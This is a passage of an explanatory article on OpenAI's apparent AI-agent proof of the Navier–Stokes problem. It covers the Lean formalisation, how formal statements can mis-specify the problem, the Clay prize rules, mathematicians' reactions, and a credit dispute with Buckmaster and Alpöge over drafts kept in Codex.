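OpenAI gave the different statements to separate groups of agents. It also set them easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, without using an external force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

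GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version. With so many agents producing arguments, a judge with even a small error rate could easily have accepted a false proof.

### Does the formal statement match the problem?

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository holds the Lean proofs and lists three formal results: statements C and D for every positive viscosity, and the unforced Euler result. Outsiders can download the files and run the check. The repository also gives instructions for using Comparator, a tool that compares the proved theorem with a separately written statement and checks which axioms the proof uses.

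Lean checks the formal proof but not OpenAI's 166-page manuscript or its description of the vortex. People have to read the manuscript to check whether it gives the same argument as the formal proof. They also have to confirm that the Lean theorem means the same thing as the institute's problem.

A small mistake in a formal statement can make a hard problem easy. For example, if OpenAI's version failed to require that the force stay smooth at the moment of the singularity, one could prove it by choosing a velocity that becomes infinite and calculating the force. An extra assumption about the fluid could also make the theorem easier. Lean would accept either proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether the theorem states the problem the author meant to solve.

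Lean users have found such mistakes in earlier versions of this problem. In a discussion on their forum, Lean Zulip (2025), Kim Morrison questioned a formal statement that a smooth solution either exists or breaks down, because the starting conditions were already part of the "problem" that was assumed. If "breaks down" just means that no smooth solution exists, this statement is true of any particular fluid by logic alone.

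In a later discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), Tomas Skrivan examined a claimed proof that was said to use a statement from the same collection. He thought the statement was wrong and pointed out that it represented the solution's end time as an ordinary number. A solution that lasts only a finite time may therefore have satisfied it. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so such a statement would not capture the open question.

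Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a collection whose formal version of a quantum physics problem contained a contradictory axiom until September 2026. The collection's maintainers fixed that error but say a two-dimensional toy model could still satisfy the statement, so it remains too weak.

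Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a separate Lean version of all four statements. It notes that the institute's document includes errata, so even a careful translator has to decide what some passages mean. A Lean proof that OpenAI's statement implies Google DeepMind's would be a useful check, because the same translation error is less likely to appear in both. Experts would still need to read at least one of the two statements, but that takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

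### Publication, acceptance and the prize

The institute will not award a prize because a computer has accepted a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from September 2018, does not mention formal verification. It sets these conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published a complete solution. The institute may relax this requirement if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct.
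- At least two years have passed since that publication.
- The world's mathematicians generally accept the solution after examining it rigorously. The institute may consider independent papers, conferences and awards as evidence of this.
- The solution answers the questions in the official description.

If the institute then decides that the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. It makes its own decision after receiving the committee's report. The institute keeps its deliberations private and does not explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluated.

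OpenAI published the result on its own website, which by itself does not meet the normal publication rule. If a suitable journal published the proof in early 2027, the institute could not consider a prize until early 2029. The institute accepts no direct submissions, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor de que la IA* reports that the institute said the problem had apparently been solved but that its review would take time. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result but that further scrutiny lay ahead. There is therefore strong evidence that the result is correct, but it does not yet have the formal acceptance the prize requires.

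Even when a computer has checked a proof, the waiting period gives experts time to compare the formal statement with the informal one, trace the ideas to earlier work and write an explanation that others can follow.

### What mathematicians learn from a checked proof

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the AI's proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that people had so far struggled to extract any understanding from it. Much of the problem's value lay in the new methods mathematicians hoped to gain by solving it, and they can't use those methods until someone explains them.

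A valid proof may also be less original than its announcement implies. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results as solutions to, or substantial progress on, long-standing problems. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect this because it treats borrowed and original arguments the same way.

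When a result has no Lean proof, human readers have to check whether it is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research problems, acknowledged that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". Suppose an automated research system produced 500 manuscripts, 200 of them without a formal proof, and that 5% of those 200 contained a serious error. About ten would be wrong, and readers would not know which. If an expert needed 40 hours to assess each of the 500 for correctness, originality and importance, the review would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. A Lean proof would save the time spent checking steps, but someone would still have to read the statement and decide whether the result matters.

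Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI later set up an advisory group of mathematicians. NPR reports that the group will help review and publicise new results but will not advise on how fast OpenAI pursues them.

### Drafts in Codex

A dispute about credit began on the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who took part in a private capacity. They built on the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and, in August, obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They published the result hours before the announcement.

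Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex. According to La Opinión, Buckmaster asked whether these drafts could have contributed to OpenAI's work, but stressed that he was not accusing anyone. He also criticised how OpenAI had dealt with him before the announcement. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

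OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed user data to solve the problem. It first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Days later, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough on Euler, but the collaboration had begun about a year earlier, so the later statement does not cover all of the pair's work. Outsiders cannot verify either statement without access to OpenAI's training records.

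OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler results are different, since OpenAI's needs no external force. These differences are evidence against direct copying, but they do not rule out a more general influence. Similarities would not prove copying either, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and might have found the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa there.

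OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Even a vague rumour can help a search by suggesting that a problem is within reach and worth the expense. The agents' success is therefore weaker evidence that they could have chosen and solved the problem unaided. OpenAI's researchers also decided where to concentrate the agents and which intermediate results to give them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

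As with Anthropic's enzyme system, the dispute over credit does not affect whether the result is correct. Under its rules, the Clay institute also considers credit separately from correctness, paying special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may name those people in the citation or include them in the award.
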